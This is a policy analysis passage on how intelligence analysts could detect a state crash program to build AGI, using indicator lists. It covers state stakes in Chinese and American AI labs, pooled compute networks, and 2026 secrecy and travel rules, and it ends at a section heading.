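### Keep the list in use

The analyst has to know the normal level of each item before calling anything abnormal. If four senior researchers leave China's leading labs in a typical quarter without naming a new employer, six such departures would mean little, but fifteen would deserve an explanation. Two or three years of past data will usually reveal seasonal patterns, such as a burst of official targets whenever a government publishes a plan or budget. A change in vocabulary, such as Washington's switch to "Super Intelligence", can make it impossible to compare newer data reliably with older data.

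Every item also needs a source, a schedule and a named person to watch it. In Grabo's experience, indicator lists often went into a collector's safe and stayed there. Collectors needed to know exactly what to look for in their own area. Someone who follows electricity in one Chinese province should therefore get a short note about substations there, not the whole list.

Analysts should record observations in a chronology, ordered by when events happened rather than when reports arrived. Grabo considered this the most useful method in warning, though laborious. If a lab cancels a product, a ministry moves an official and a utility changes its construction schedule in the same week, analysts will see the coincidence in a chronology even if the three reports arrive months apart. It may mean nothing, but it gives them a reason to look for a single decision behind all three changes.

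Some items will stop being useful. "Senior officials mention AGI" might once have singled out an unusual government, but it cannot when officials everywhere mention AGI. Analysts should retire such items and record why, so that nobody later mistakes their removal for a sign that the danger has passed. The CIA guide recommends reassessing warning indicators regularly. It also suggests a "premortem", in which analysts assume their current judgment is wrong and try to explain how that could have happened.

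### What happened when CSET tried it

The CSET study has the closest published example of such a list. Its appendix contains 31 general indicators, 20 research topics and a long list of keywords in English and Chinese. The researchers searched for the keywords in scholarly paper collections, websites, news feeds and their own database, and used the results to alert human analysts.

A July 2022 study of China's work toward general AI covered more than signs of a crash program. Its indicators were meant to track who in China was taking which steps, whether through ordinary machine learning, imitation of the brain or links between brains and computers. This is why the list includes items such as more research on monkeys and other primates. But many of the entries are too vague to test. "Expansion of physical plant", "expressions of intent", "increased budgets" and "investment decisions" are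 listed without a size, date or normal level. Since the study came out, the boom in commercial AI has triggered many of these items almost continuously in both China and the United States.

The keywords also needed testing on old data. They include "relative strength index (RSI)", a measure used by stock traders, perhaps because AI researchers use the same initials for recursive self-improvement. A test would quickly have turned up articles about share prices. The authors called the lists a first attempt and invited experts to improve them.

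The first of the study's two trials concerned Xiamen University, where Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project until 2011. A 2017 worldwide survey of AGI programs had dropped the university. When Hannas and colleagues searched in 2021, they found a reinvigorated AI institute, researchers who spoke of AGI as a goal, and 93 papers co-written with people at the technology company Tencent. They also found that publications on AGI themes had dipped only temporarily after the earlier project closed, and concluded that the university was moving back toward AGI research and may never have left it.

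That is a reasonable conclusion about research interests, but it is weak evidence of state direction. The authors acknowledge that the joint papers prove only that people collaborated, and many universities with an active AI department would have similar links. They also found no "hot" AGI program at Xiamen, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". An analyst looking for a crash program could not dismiss that difference so easily, because the absence of an intensive effort would be evidence against such a program.

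In the second trial, the team missed the rise of Wuhan as a center for advanced AI. A computing center opened there in May 2021, and that month a state research institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a general AI platform. Wuhan University's information management school had been China's most prolific publisher of AI papers in one large journal database in 2015 and was second in 2020, yet it had not appeared in the team's earlier research.

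The authors blamed the lack of "a robust monitoring protocol". Their own account supports this, because they already had one of the clues. In 2020 they had compiled a table of Chinese government grants for research linking AI and the brain, averaging slightly under $120,000. They left out a $10.2 million grant to a professor in Wuhan, nearly 90 times the average, because it was so unusual. They also left out a $2.8 million grant to another Wuhan professor. A rule that someone must investigate any grant more than ten times the average would have caught both.

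Neither trial provides much evidence of accuracy. The team looked at Xiamen because it already knew about the earlier project, and recognized the signs in Wuhan only in hindsight. The study gives no count of false alarms. For a permanent operation, the team wanted about eleven people, six of them linguists.

### A sample list

Six of the items below begin with a phrase from the CSET list, followed by a testable version of it. All time windows would start on 1 January 2027. The ratings are judgments, and the thresholds are illustrative. An analyst should adjust the thresholds after measuring what is normal in the country concerned.

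| Group | Item | Diagnosticity | Lead time | Collection | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Concentrations (movements) of known actors": 30 senior researchers from at least three rival labs join one state-run project within six months | High | Months to years | Medium | Hard |
| Control | One official gains power to assign chips and staff across two or more private labs | High | Months to years | Hard | Medium |
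| Control | Two rival labs stop work on their next main models in the same quarter without announcing a merger | Medium | Months | Medium | Medium |
| Secrecy | "'Disappearance' of significant researchers": 10 of 100 tracked researchers stop publishing and speaking within six months, against a normal level of two | Medium | Months to years | Easy | Medium |
| Secrecy | Three of the ten most-published labs release nothing on training methods for six months | Low | Months to years | Easy | Easy |
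| Secrecy | The state imposes exit bans or security clearances on most training staff at three labs within a year | Medium | Months to years | Medium | Medium |
| Chips | "Concentrations of compute resources": one state-directed user receives a quarter of the country's new AI chips over six months | High | Months to years | Hard | Hard |
| Chips | Cloud companies withdraw 20,000 H100-equivalents from paying customers within a month without a technical or commercial reason | Medium | Days to months | Medium | Hard |
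| Power | "Expansion of physical plant": a site with no known commercial customer adds 300 megawatts within a year, in half the usual construction time | Medium | One to three years | Easy | Hard |
| Power | A grid operator cuts supply to factories on ten days in a quarter to keep one AI site running | High | Weeks to months | Medium | Hard |
| Money | "Increased budgets": the central government commits $10 billion to one AI project outside the normal budget process within a year | High | One to three years | Hard | Medium |
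| Money | Contractors at one AI site receive 30 percent above market prices for early delivery, on at least three contracts within a year | Medium | Months to years | Hard | Hard |
| Money | One research group receives a grant ten times its program's average during the year | Low | Years | Easy | Medium |
| Rhetoric | "Expressions of intent": the top leader sets a year for achieving AGI and names the person responsible, by the end of 2027 | Medium | Years | Easy | Easy |
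| Rhetoric | Officials stop mentioning a published AGI target for six months | Low | Months to years | Easy | Easy |

The indicators that best distinguish a crash program from other explanations are not easy to collect. An analyst who listed whatever was easiest to count would end up with many observations that fit every explanation.

### How lists go wrong

Adding up the ticks on an indicator list can mislead in either direction. Grabo wrote, "The mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning". She explained that even a major crisis involves only a small part of a long list, and that collectors see only some of that part, so the total can be low in a real crisis. The total can also be too high, because the items are not independent. A single large state data center could produce ticks under chips, power and money.

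Grabo's questions about whether a state is preparing for war can help analysts interpret the evidence as a whole. She asked whether its leaders were committed to the goal, whether force could achieve it, whether they had the means, whether they had run out of other options, and whether they could tolerate the risk. The question about other options is particularly useful for AGI, because a government that expects its private labs to build AGI first has less reason to take them over. If an analyst in Beijing sees huge American data centers but no sign that Washington has lost patience with its companies, a crash program is a weaker explanation for the construction. Leaders can still act rashly, and Grabo warned that these questions would not have predicted the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba.

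Another mistake is to imagine only one kind of program. Several items in the table would work best for detecting a central project that gathers researchers and chips in one place. A state could instead keep its companies nominally separate and give each a share of the work. To detect that, analysts would need different items, such as rival labs suddenly sharing training code or officials dividing research problems among them. Writing a short list for each kind of program would expose such gaps in the table.

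Analysts also tend to assume that a rival works as their own side does, a habit known as mirror-imaging. In 1962 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, judged that putting missiles in Cuba was too risky and out of character for Soviet leaders. An American might look for a Chinese program in the defense ministry because the Pentagon would be a natural home for an American one. A Chinese analyst might assume that American labs already take orders from Washington and read an ordinary corporate decision as state policy. Country experts can help, but they have blind spots too. According to Grabo, "old China hands" were the most resistant to the idea that China would enter the Korean War.

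On a busy day, it is easy to mistake an unchecked item for a negative. Grabo insisted on separating true negatives from a lack of information. A report of "Troop movements, negative" meant little to her unless the collector also said which parts of the country had been covered. Each item therefore needs at least three possible entries: seen, looked for and not seen, and not checked. The second should include where people looked. "No unusual departures from Chinese labs" is a weak finding if the person responsible follows only English-language profiles.

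Suppose analysts have checked four of the fifteen items and found one. Reporting this as "one found, three looked for and not found, eleven unchecked" shows a minister how little anyone knows. "One indication out of fifteen" is also true, but the minister would probably find it reassuring.

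## State takeover or merger of AI labs and compute

An analyst who checks only whether a rival has nationalized its AI labs could miss a crash program run through labs the state doesn't own, or infer one where the state owns a lab but doesn't direct its research. It is more useful to rank the forms of state control from loosest to tightest and identify the records that would reveal each one.

| Step | Where it would show | Diagnosticity |
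|---|---|---|
| Guidance and subsidy | Published plans, subsidy rules, fund announcements | Low |
| State shares, board seats or party posts | Company registers, listing prospectuses, articles of association | Low, unless the rights cover research decisions |
| Compulsory reporting | Regulations, executive orders, registers of algorithms | Low |
| Compulsory sharing of compute | Legal orders, procurement notices, canceled cloud contracts | Medium; high if one project receives most of it |
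| Transfer of staff | Authors' affiliations, professional profiles, personnel notices | High if rival labs lose people to one project |
| Merger or public ownership | Company registers, stock exchange notices, legislation | Medium |
| One command over research | Appointment orders, internal instructions, insiders' accounts | High, but rarely public |

The ratings are judgments, and a government could skip steps. Public ownership gets only a medium rating because a state might buy a lab to save it from bankruptcy or prevent foreign ownership.

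State control of research can be hard to recognize when a lab stays private. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, offers a useful test. A government leads a project if it decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. A government would not meet the test if it could halt a company's training run but left the company to release the model as it liked, or if it received a copy of the model but had no say in the training.

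### China's stakes in its labs

The Chinese state holds shares in so many AI companies that buying into one more is weak evidence of a crash program. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with state-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026).

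Small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, attract more suspicion. Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate ownership data, thinks Xi Jinping originally wanted them so that media companies could grow with outside money while the state kept some influence. A 1 percent stake can carry a board seat, a veto over strategic decisions and the power to approve content. Sayari lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies affected. Other governments also hold golden shares. Britain can use its share in Royal Mail to veto a move of the company's headquarters, Caixin Global (2026) reports.

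To run a crash program, a state needs the power to make a company do things such as hand its chips to a rival. A golden share alone usually gives the state only a veto over the company's decisions.

The Chinese state's most closely watched stake is in DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose cheap, capable models surprised American observers in early 2025. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first funding round with outside investors, raising about 50 billion yuan. Most of them had to invest through a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, which gave them no voting rights and locked up their money for five years. The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that invested directly and received voting rights, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Reuters relayed the story but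 could not verify it.

The state fund that invested in DeepSeek could not override the founder, Liang, unless it also has a veto. CIW's newsletter commentary, *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, claims that the fund's vote amounts to direct state influence over DeepSeek's models, licensing and foreign deals. But it also reports that the fund put in roughly 1 billion yuan and that Liang controlled about 84 percent of the company before the round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, puts the company's value at about 400 billion yuan, so the state's money would have bought around a quarter of 1 percent. The company registration that CIW cites dates from April, before the state invested, and shows only that Liang had raised his direct holding from 1 percent to 34 percent. An analyst would need later filings or the articles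 of association to check whether the fund has a veto.

More state money came in October, when some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined another DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The terms these investors received matter more than who they are.

Such terms can be hard to find because private companies have no routine duty to publish them. DeepSeek never announced its June funding round. Some of the first public evidence came from a luggage maker, which told the stock exchange in July that a fund it had invested in held an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek (AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*). Analysts may learn about a change of control sooner if they watch a lab's investors as well as the lab.

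The Chinese state has also taken board seats and required companies to report to it for reasons that have little to do with AGI. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, when state bodies took seats on some boards and regulators created a compulsory register of algorithms. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. If they are right, new controls would be more surprising, and better evidence of a crash program, if Chinese leaders imposed them while they thought they were behind.

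### Pooled compute

China launched its National Integrated Computing Network in 2022, under the slogan "Eastern Data, Western Computing". It has eight planned hubs and ten data center clusters, and sends work from the crowded coast to western provinces with land and cheap power. A start-up in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Inner Mongolia, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains. The network pools capacity from public and private data centers, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). A separate national network links supercomputing centers and offers computing time to researchers and companies through a shared online platform.

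So far the public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is widening access to compute, though to an outsider this could look like gathering the country's chips for one purpose. Chinese cities issue vouchers that typically pay 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute for training. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000. Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million, which would still pay for only a tiny part of a frontier training effort.

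A national compute network could serve many companies or concentrate its chips on one state project. The operators of a network with 100,000 chips could rent 100 to each of 1,000 companies, or give 60,000 to a state project and leave the companies to share the rest. The buildings, power use and most of the scheduling software would be the same in both cases. China's latest five-year plan, approved in March 2026, includes national monitoring and dispatch of compute, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Officials could use such a system to find spare machines for small companies or to take machines away from them.

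An analyst therefore needs to know who receives the capacity and who loses it. A crash program would become more plausible if cities suspended their vouchers, private data centers had to break contracts, and one user's share rose sharply. But a modest reallocation might only be an attempt to reduce waste, since China allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently, according to RAND. The network's sites are too far apart for a main training run, so a crash program would probably also have to gather many chips at one site.

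### Rival labs and rival provinces

China has state-backed labs that could house a national project. Zhejiang Lab, for example, is a joint venture founded in 2017 by the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. But several such labs exist, with different local sponsors, and RAND credits private companies with most of the growth in Chinese AI.

Chinese AI companies compete hard for the same people. DeepSeek lost researchers to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and CIW thinks DeepSeek raised money mainly to keep the rest. A state that put its labs under a single command would have little reason to let them bid against one another for scarce staff.

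The companies have also been raising money from the public. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of DeepSeek's rivals, trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Jiang put their market values in June at $95 billion and $17.7 billion. DeepSeek has begun preparing for a listing in Shanghai. A listed company has to explain large changes in its business to shareholders, which makes a secret program harder to run. Listing doesn't rule out state direction, since many arms manufacturers are listed, but it creates a record that analysts can use. If DeepSeek abandoned its planned listing without a financial reason and its rivals delisted around the same time, that would be a possible warning sign.

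State investors back competing labs, too. In May, the Beijing AI Industry Fund and the state-owned operator China Mobile appeared on the shareholder list of Moonshot, another rival (Yicai Global (2026)). WireScreen (2026), another ownership data company, studied five Chinese AI start-ups and found that each had a different mix of founders, technology platforms and the state.

Chinese provinces duplicate one another's efforts because local officials win promotion by showing results in favored industries. The provinces bid for the same AI companies with vouchers, funds and free offices. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. She sees the glut of state-backed ventures as a product of industrial policy, like the earlier gluts in solar panels and electric vehicles. In a crash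 program, duplicated work would serve one goal, but the provinces are paying for robots, factory software and chatbots, often to help their local economies.

This evidence puts China firmly on the first three steps of the scale and partly on the fourth. Public records show no transfer of staff from rival labs into one project, no forced merger and no single command, though a small project inside one lab or a military institute might not appear in them. The Cairo Review's essay suggests that even in a crisis Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, a stronger party presence, compulsory government access and control over compute. The labs would keep their names and, on paper, their owners.

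*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines a faster sequence, though it offers no evidence about China's plans. In the story, Chinese leaders decide in mid-2026 that they are falling behind. They bring researchers from the leading companies into a collective under one invented company, "DeepCent", where they share methods and compute. The state then builds a secure zone beside a nuclear power station and sends most new chips there. Staff and chips move early in this scenario, so an analyst who waited for a change of ownership could be months late. In reality, DeepSeek was raising private money and losing staff to its competitors in the summer of 2026.

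### What Beijing would see in Washington

The United States could move a long way toward state control of AI labs and compute under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Such an order for a computing cluster or a training run would be strong evidence of a crash program, especially if it covered several labs. It would also be hard to hide, because companies pass the priority down to their suppliers.

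President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act less forcefully, requiring developers of powerful models to report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His June 2026 order rejects licensing and lets labs voluntarily give the government access to models 30 days before release, according to The Cairo Review. Some AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects this access, even though the order makes it voluntary.

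The US government has also intervened without a settled procedure. In 2026 it had the AI company Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model because officials believed users could bypass the model's safeguards. That looks more like fear of misuse than a rush to AGI, because it held back a finished product. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers also work inside the National Security Agency, helping with cyber operations against China. A Chinese analyst should treat this as serious evidence of military use but weak evidence of a crash program, because one company's engineers are helping an agency use an existing model.

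The Trump administration has reportedly discussed taking stakes in OpenAI and other labs, and it already holds one in the chipmaker Intel. The Wire China links the idea of lab stakes to support from both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders for a public fund that would share AI wealth with ordinary citizens. A stake meant to pay dividends would be poor evidence that the government controls a lab's research.

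The Genesis Mission sounds much more like a crash program. Trump's executive order of November 2025 compared it with the Manhattan Project, put the Energy Department in charge and set deadlines, including a first demonstration within 270 days. But its purpose is to use AI for science. The department must combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal data into one platform and apply it to problems such as fusion and new materials. The order set no goal of building AGI and gave the department no command over private labs, which take part by agreement. As with China's networks, an analyst would need to know whether many research teams use the pooled machines or one project takes them over.

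In September 2026, executives of leading AI companies signed a White House accord promising to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it is voluntary and so gives the state very little control.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is harder to interpret. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, a military service with its own troops and budget. The new force's leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff (Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). Jay Clayton, who leads it, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

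Its actual duties are modest. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the government should respond. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The Force will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and it will consult consumer groups and religious organizations, which the command of a secret project would be unlikely to do. A recommendation that labs pool their chips or researchers would move the United States much further up the scale.

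### A forecast of an American project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for a three-hour online workshop. Participants were asked to assume that someone in the United States would, by the end of 2035, build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They then estimated the chance that a project that counts as government-led under the test described above would build it.

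The experts and forecasters first answered alone, then saw one another's estimates and reasons, along with data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the very large projects in the data but only 23 percent of the notable AI developments. After a discussion, the participants' final answers averaged 34 percent, with the experts at 40 percent and the forecasters at 28 percent.

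| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government lab | 4% |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

The average 90 percent range was wide, from 11 to 61 percent, and few participants changed their minds after the discussion. The workshop also took place before the events of 2026. The 34 percent estimate is conditional on the system being built and covers only the first project to build it, so it is not the chance that the US government is running a crash program now or will start one. A government-led project could also proceed at an ordinary pace.

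The breakdown by form is more useful to an analyst than the 34 percent total. Consortiums and private contractors account for 23 of the 34 percentage points, and either arrangement could leave the labs in private hands, so Chinese analysts who looked only for nationalization would miss most of the projects that participants considered likely. They would also miss many if they watched only the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, since participants gave a civilian body such as the Energy Department a 54 percent chance of running any successful project. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it, in which case there might be no merger or transfer of staff to detect beforehand.

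## New secrecy rules for AI work

A government can run a crash program through labs without owning or merging them. In that case, new secrecy rules may be the first change outsiders notice. But states and companies restrict information for many reasons, so it helps to sort the rules into three kinds.

Retention rules, such as exit permits for engineers, export licenses for software and bans on foreign takeovers, keep people and technology in the country. Commercial secrecy rules protect a company from its competitors through measures such as confidentiality agreements or limits on which employees can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with enough chips could use to run it). Under concealment rules, the state hides a project by classifying results, requiring security clearances, moving staff to isolated sites or stopping a lab from releasing its models.

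An analyst can distinguish these kinds of secrecy by asking who can no longer see the work. An engineer in Hangzhou who needs permission to fly to Singapore can still publish a paper, and her employer can still sell the model she worked on. A lab that guards its training methods from rivals still wants customers to know how good its model is. Concealment rules hide the work even from the country's own customers, investors and scientists. Secrecy that broad has few commercial explanations, so only concealment rules point strongly to a crash program. They are not proof, since a narrower military project would also need them.

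### China's measures in 2026

China tightened its hold on AI staff and technology several times in 2026, almost entirely through retention rules.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Kind of rule | Evidence | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus | Retention | Published order | Manus preparing in August to become independent |
| May | Travel approval for leading AI staff at private firms | Retention | Unnamed sources | Wider by September |
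| July | Talks on limiting foreign access to top models | Mostly retention | Unnamed sources | October draft left online access open |
| 15 September | Exit bans to protect industrial and technological security | Retention | Published rules | In force |
| 28 September | Travel approval for some families | Retention | Unnamed sources | Officials had notified several people |
| 16 October | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Retention | Published draft | Still a draft on 20 November |
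| 22 October | DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to release models openly | Evidence against concealment | State-media account, partly confirmed by MiniMax | No reversal reported |

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The company started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. China's state planning agency prohibited the deal in a one-line statement that did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, writes that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under security rules from 2021.

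The first use of a power is unusual, but what happened to the company afterward matters more. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Manus announced in August that it would soon operate independently again. A state gathering talent for a crash program would have had reason to move the team into a national lab. Manus would also have been of limited use to such a program, because it had built its agent largely on other companies' models.

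The travel rules affect more people and are harder to verify. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, and some private AI engineers already had to report their trips. Officials reportedly choose who needs approval by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. A list of these people would be useful for staffing a crash program, but also for stopping American companies from hiring them.

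By late September, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Restricting families makes sense if officials fear that an executive will emigrate, because few people would leave for good without their children. It does much less to hide a project, because an executive's children are unlikely to know about it.

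None of this clearly meets the sample list's item, which calls for exit bans or clearances covering most training staff at three labs. The reports name two companies and don't give the number of staff at either who need approval. An analyst should leave the item open until the numbers are known.

The July talks came closest to concealment. Reuters' unnamed sources described meetings in which the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had considered making leaks of AI technology an offense under national security law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had gone further, proposing to bar the most sensitive frontier models from public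 release or restrict them to domestic use. An official court journal published a summary. It matters a good deal which of the two Beijing adopts, if either, because a ban on release would be a concealment rule, while a restriction to domestic use would only be a retention rule.

The export controls that Beijing proposed in October were milder. They would ban the export of 6 of the 23 AI technologies and require a license for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A model's core technology, including its weights and training methods, could need a license if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train or has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The training threshold is about 2.6 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1, so the controls are aimed at very large models.

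But foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and APIs (which let other software send requests to a model), as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain. The ministry promises automatic licenses for new open-source releases, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

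Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists proposed export bans that include one on models trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data most important to national security, and one on high-performance agents for defense or core government systems. These two bans suggest that Beijing has, or expects to have, models for sensitive state work. But those models could belong to an ordinary military program, and an export ban does not show how large they are or whether anyone is rushing to build them.

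Six days after the proposal, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The companies had completed a registration, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal distinguish from an export license, so "approval" overstates what they received. MiniMax confirmed only that it had registered some recent and upcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

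The announcement is still good evidence against concealment at these two labs. Anyone can download an open model's weights and study them, and a government hiding its progress would be unlikely to help a lab publish its best work. But it might let a lab such as DeepSeek release one model while keeping a stronger one for the state, and the registration would look the same.

On 20 November, five days after the comment period closed, Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. The duty to register exports was already in force.

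### Other reasons for the rules

Foreign recruitment is the simplest explanation for the Manus order and the travel rules. Manus built its team and product in China, moved them to Singapore, and then came under American ownership. Reuters' sources say Beijing also investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad. But Bloomberg's sources say the travel rules were not necessarily a response to Manus.

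Retaliation probably played a part too. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls the timing of the order "hardly accidental" and points to tighter American limits on investment and chip exports. In June, Washington barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Beijing held talks on restricting its own models around the same time. But Washington's June order cannot explain Beijing's measures from April and May.

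China has also updated its export catalogue repeatedly. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. The October revision covers gene therapies and solar panels as well as AI, and a crash program for AGI would not require new rules on solar panels. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe such updates as a routine way to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

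Fear of copying explains only part of the draft. Each country accuses the other of stealing AI capabilities. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) gives a secondhand account of Anthropic's September claim that Moonshot had sent Claude models more than 23 million requests between May and July, and that DeepSeek had sent 12.1 million in 14 days. A developer can train its own model on the answers. The October draft leaves API access open, so foreigners could do the same to Chinese models. The draft would do more to stop a company from handing over weights or source code.

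The dispute could itself lead to new secrecy. China's internet regulator began checking whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had exposed their users' data to Anthropic, so tighter rules at either lab might be a response to that inquiry.

Of the possible motives for the rules, fear of American models is the hardest to distinguish from a crash program. According to Reuters' sources, Chinese officials worry that Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos, a model for cybersecurity work, to exploit flaws in Chinese software. That would explain why the draft bans exports of AI that writes malicious code and helps it evade detection. But the same fear could lead Beijing to start a secret project. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. A state project to build one might have staff with security clearances and unreleased models, and outsiders could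 easily mistake it for a push toward AGI.

### What Beijing would see in American secrecy

Analysts in Beijing have to sort American rules in the same way. When Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Washington had issued a retention rule, but a Chinese analyst could have mistaken the shutdown for the start of concealment. Washington lifted the controls on Fable within weeks, after Anthropic added safeguards. In early July, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organizations.

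Most American steps to protect labs from theft are also weak evidence of a crash program. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, almost exactly the threshold China proposed the following year. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering insider threats and theft. Labs otherwise set many of their own protections.

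Very strong protection against theft can resemble concealment. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. A lab at that level would need isolated networks, intensive staff screening and very few people with access to the weights. If the lab kept selling new models and publishing test results, a Chinese analyst could reasonably attribute these measures to fear of spies. If the releases also stopped, that explanation would be much weaker.

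Some Americans expect frontier research to become classified, or want the government to prepare for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the core research team would move to a secure site under a government project. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon assess such a project.

American law would make new secrecy rules for AI fairly visible. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons data, which it treats as secret from the moment anyone creates them, but no comparable statute covers AI. To classify a private lab's training methods, the government would probably need a new law, which Chinese analysts could read, or contracts that brought the work under its control.

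The contracts might be secret, but the lab would still need people with clearances. Labs that work for the Pentagon already employ some, so a Chinese analyst should look for clearance requirements in job advertisements for people who train models, since more cleared sales staff would be weak evidence of a crash program.

China's state secrets law already covers science and technology, so officials could classify a lab's work without publicly changing the law.

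### The timing problem

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he had helped make about uranium. He found none, and he noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Flerov could recognize the silence because he knew who had been publishing before, but he could no longer learn from the journals how far the Americans had got.

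The silence was also a poor guide to when the crash program began. American physicists started withholding papers in 1940, about two years before the Army put Groves in charge, so a Soviet analyst who noticed the secrecy immediately and inferred a crash program would have been wrong.

AI analysts face the same difficulty. Anyone can see when a lab stops releasing models, but analysts then have no new test results or technical reports to study, and former colleagues may stop talking. A year later, the lab's silence would be consistent with either rapid progress or failure.

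Analysts therefore need to record what is normal for each lab while it still publishes. For DeepSeek, that would include the time between releases of its main models, the researchers named on each technical report, and whether the report gives the number of chips and the length of training. Analysts should also keep copies of what the labs publish, because a lab can delete its old pages.

China's travel rules have already made some of these records less useful. A drop in Chinese attendance at foreign conferences might once have suggested that researchers had joined a secret project, but now they may just be waiting for permission to travel. Analysts should therefore not compare attendance after May 2026 directly with attendance in earlier years.

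The rules also make insiders harder to reach. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, after defecting on a visit to Paris. A Chinese lab director might now need approval to travel abroad. Beijing may have adopted the travel rules only to stop foreign companies from hiring its engineers, but the rules would still make a later crash program harder to detect.

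Once a lab stops publishing, analysts should note the date and mark as unchecked every item that depended on its publications. If they tell a minister that there are no new signs from a lab, they should also mention if it has published nothing for, say, fourteen months.

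## Chip purchases and the gathering of chips into one cluster
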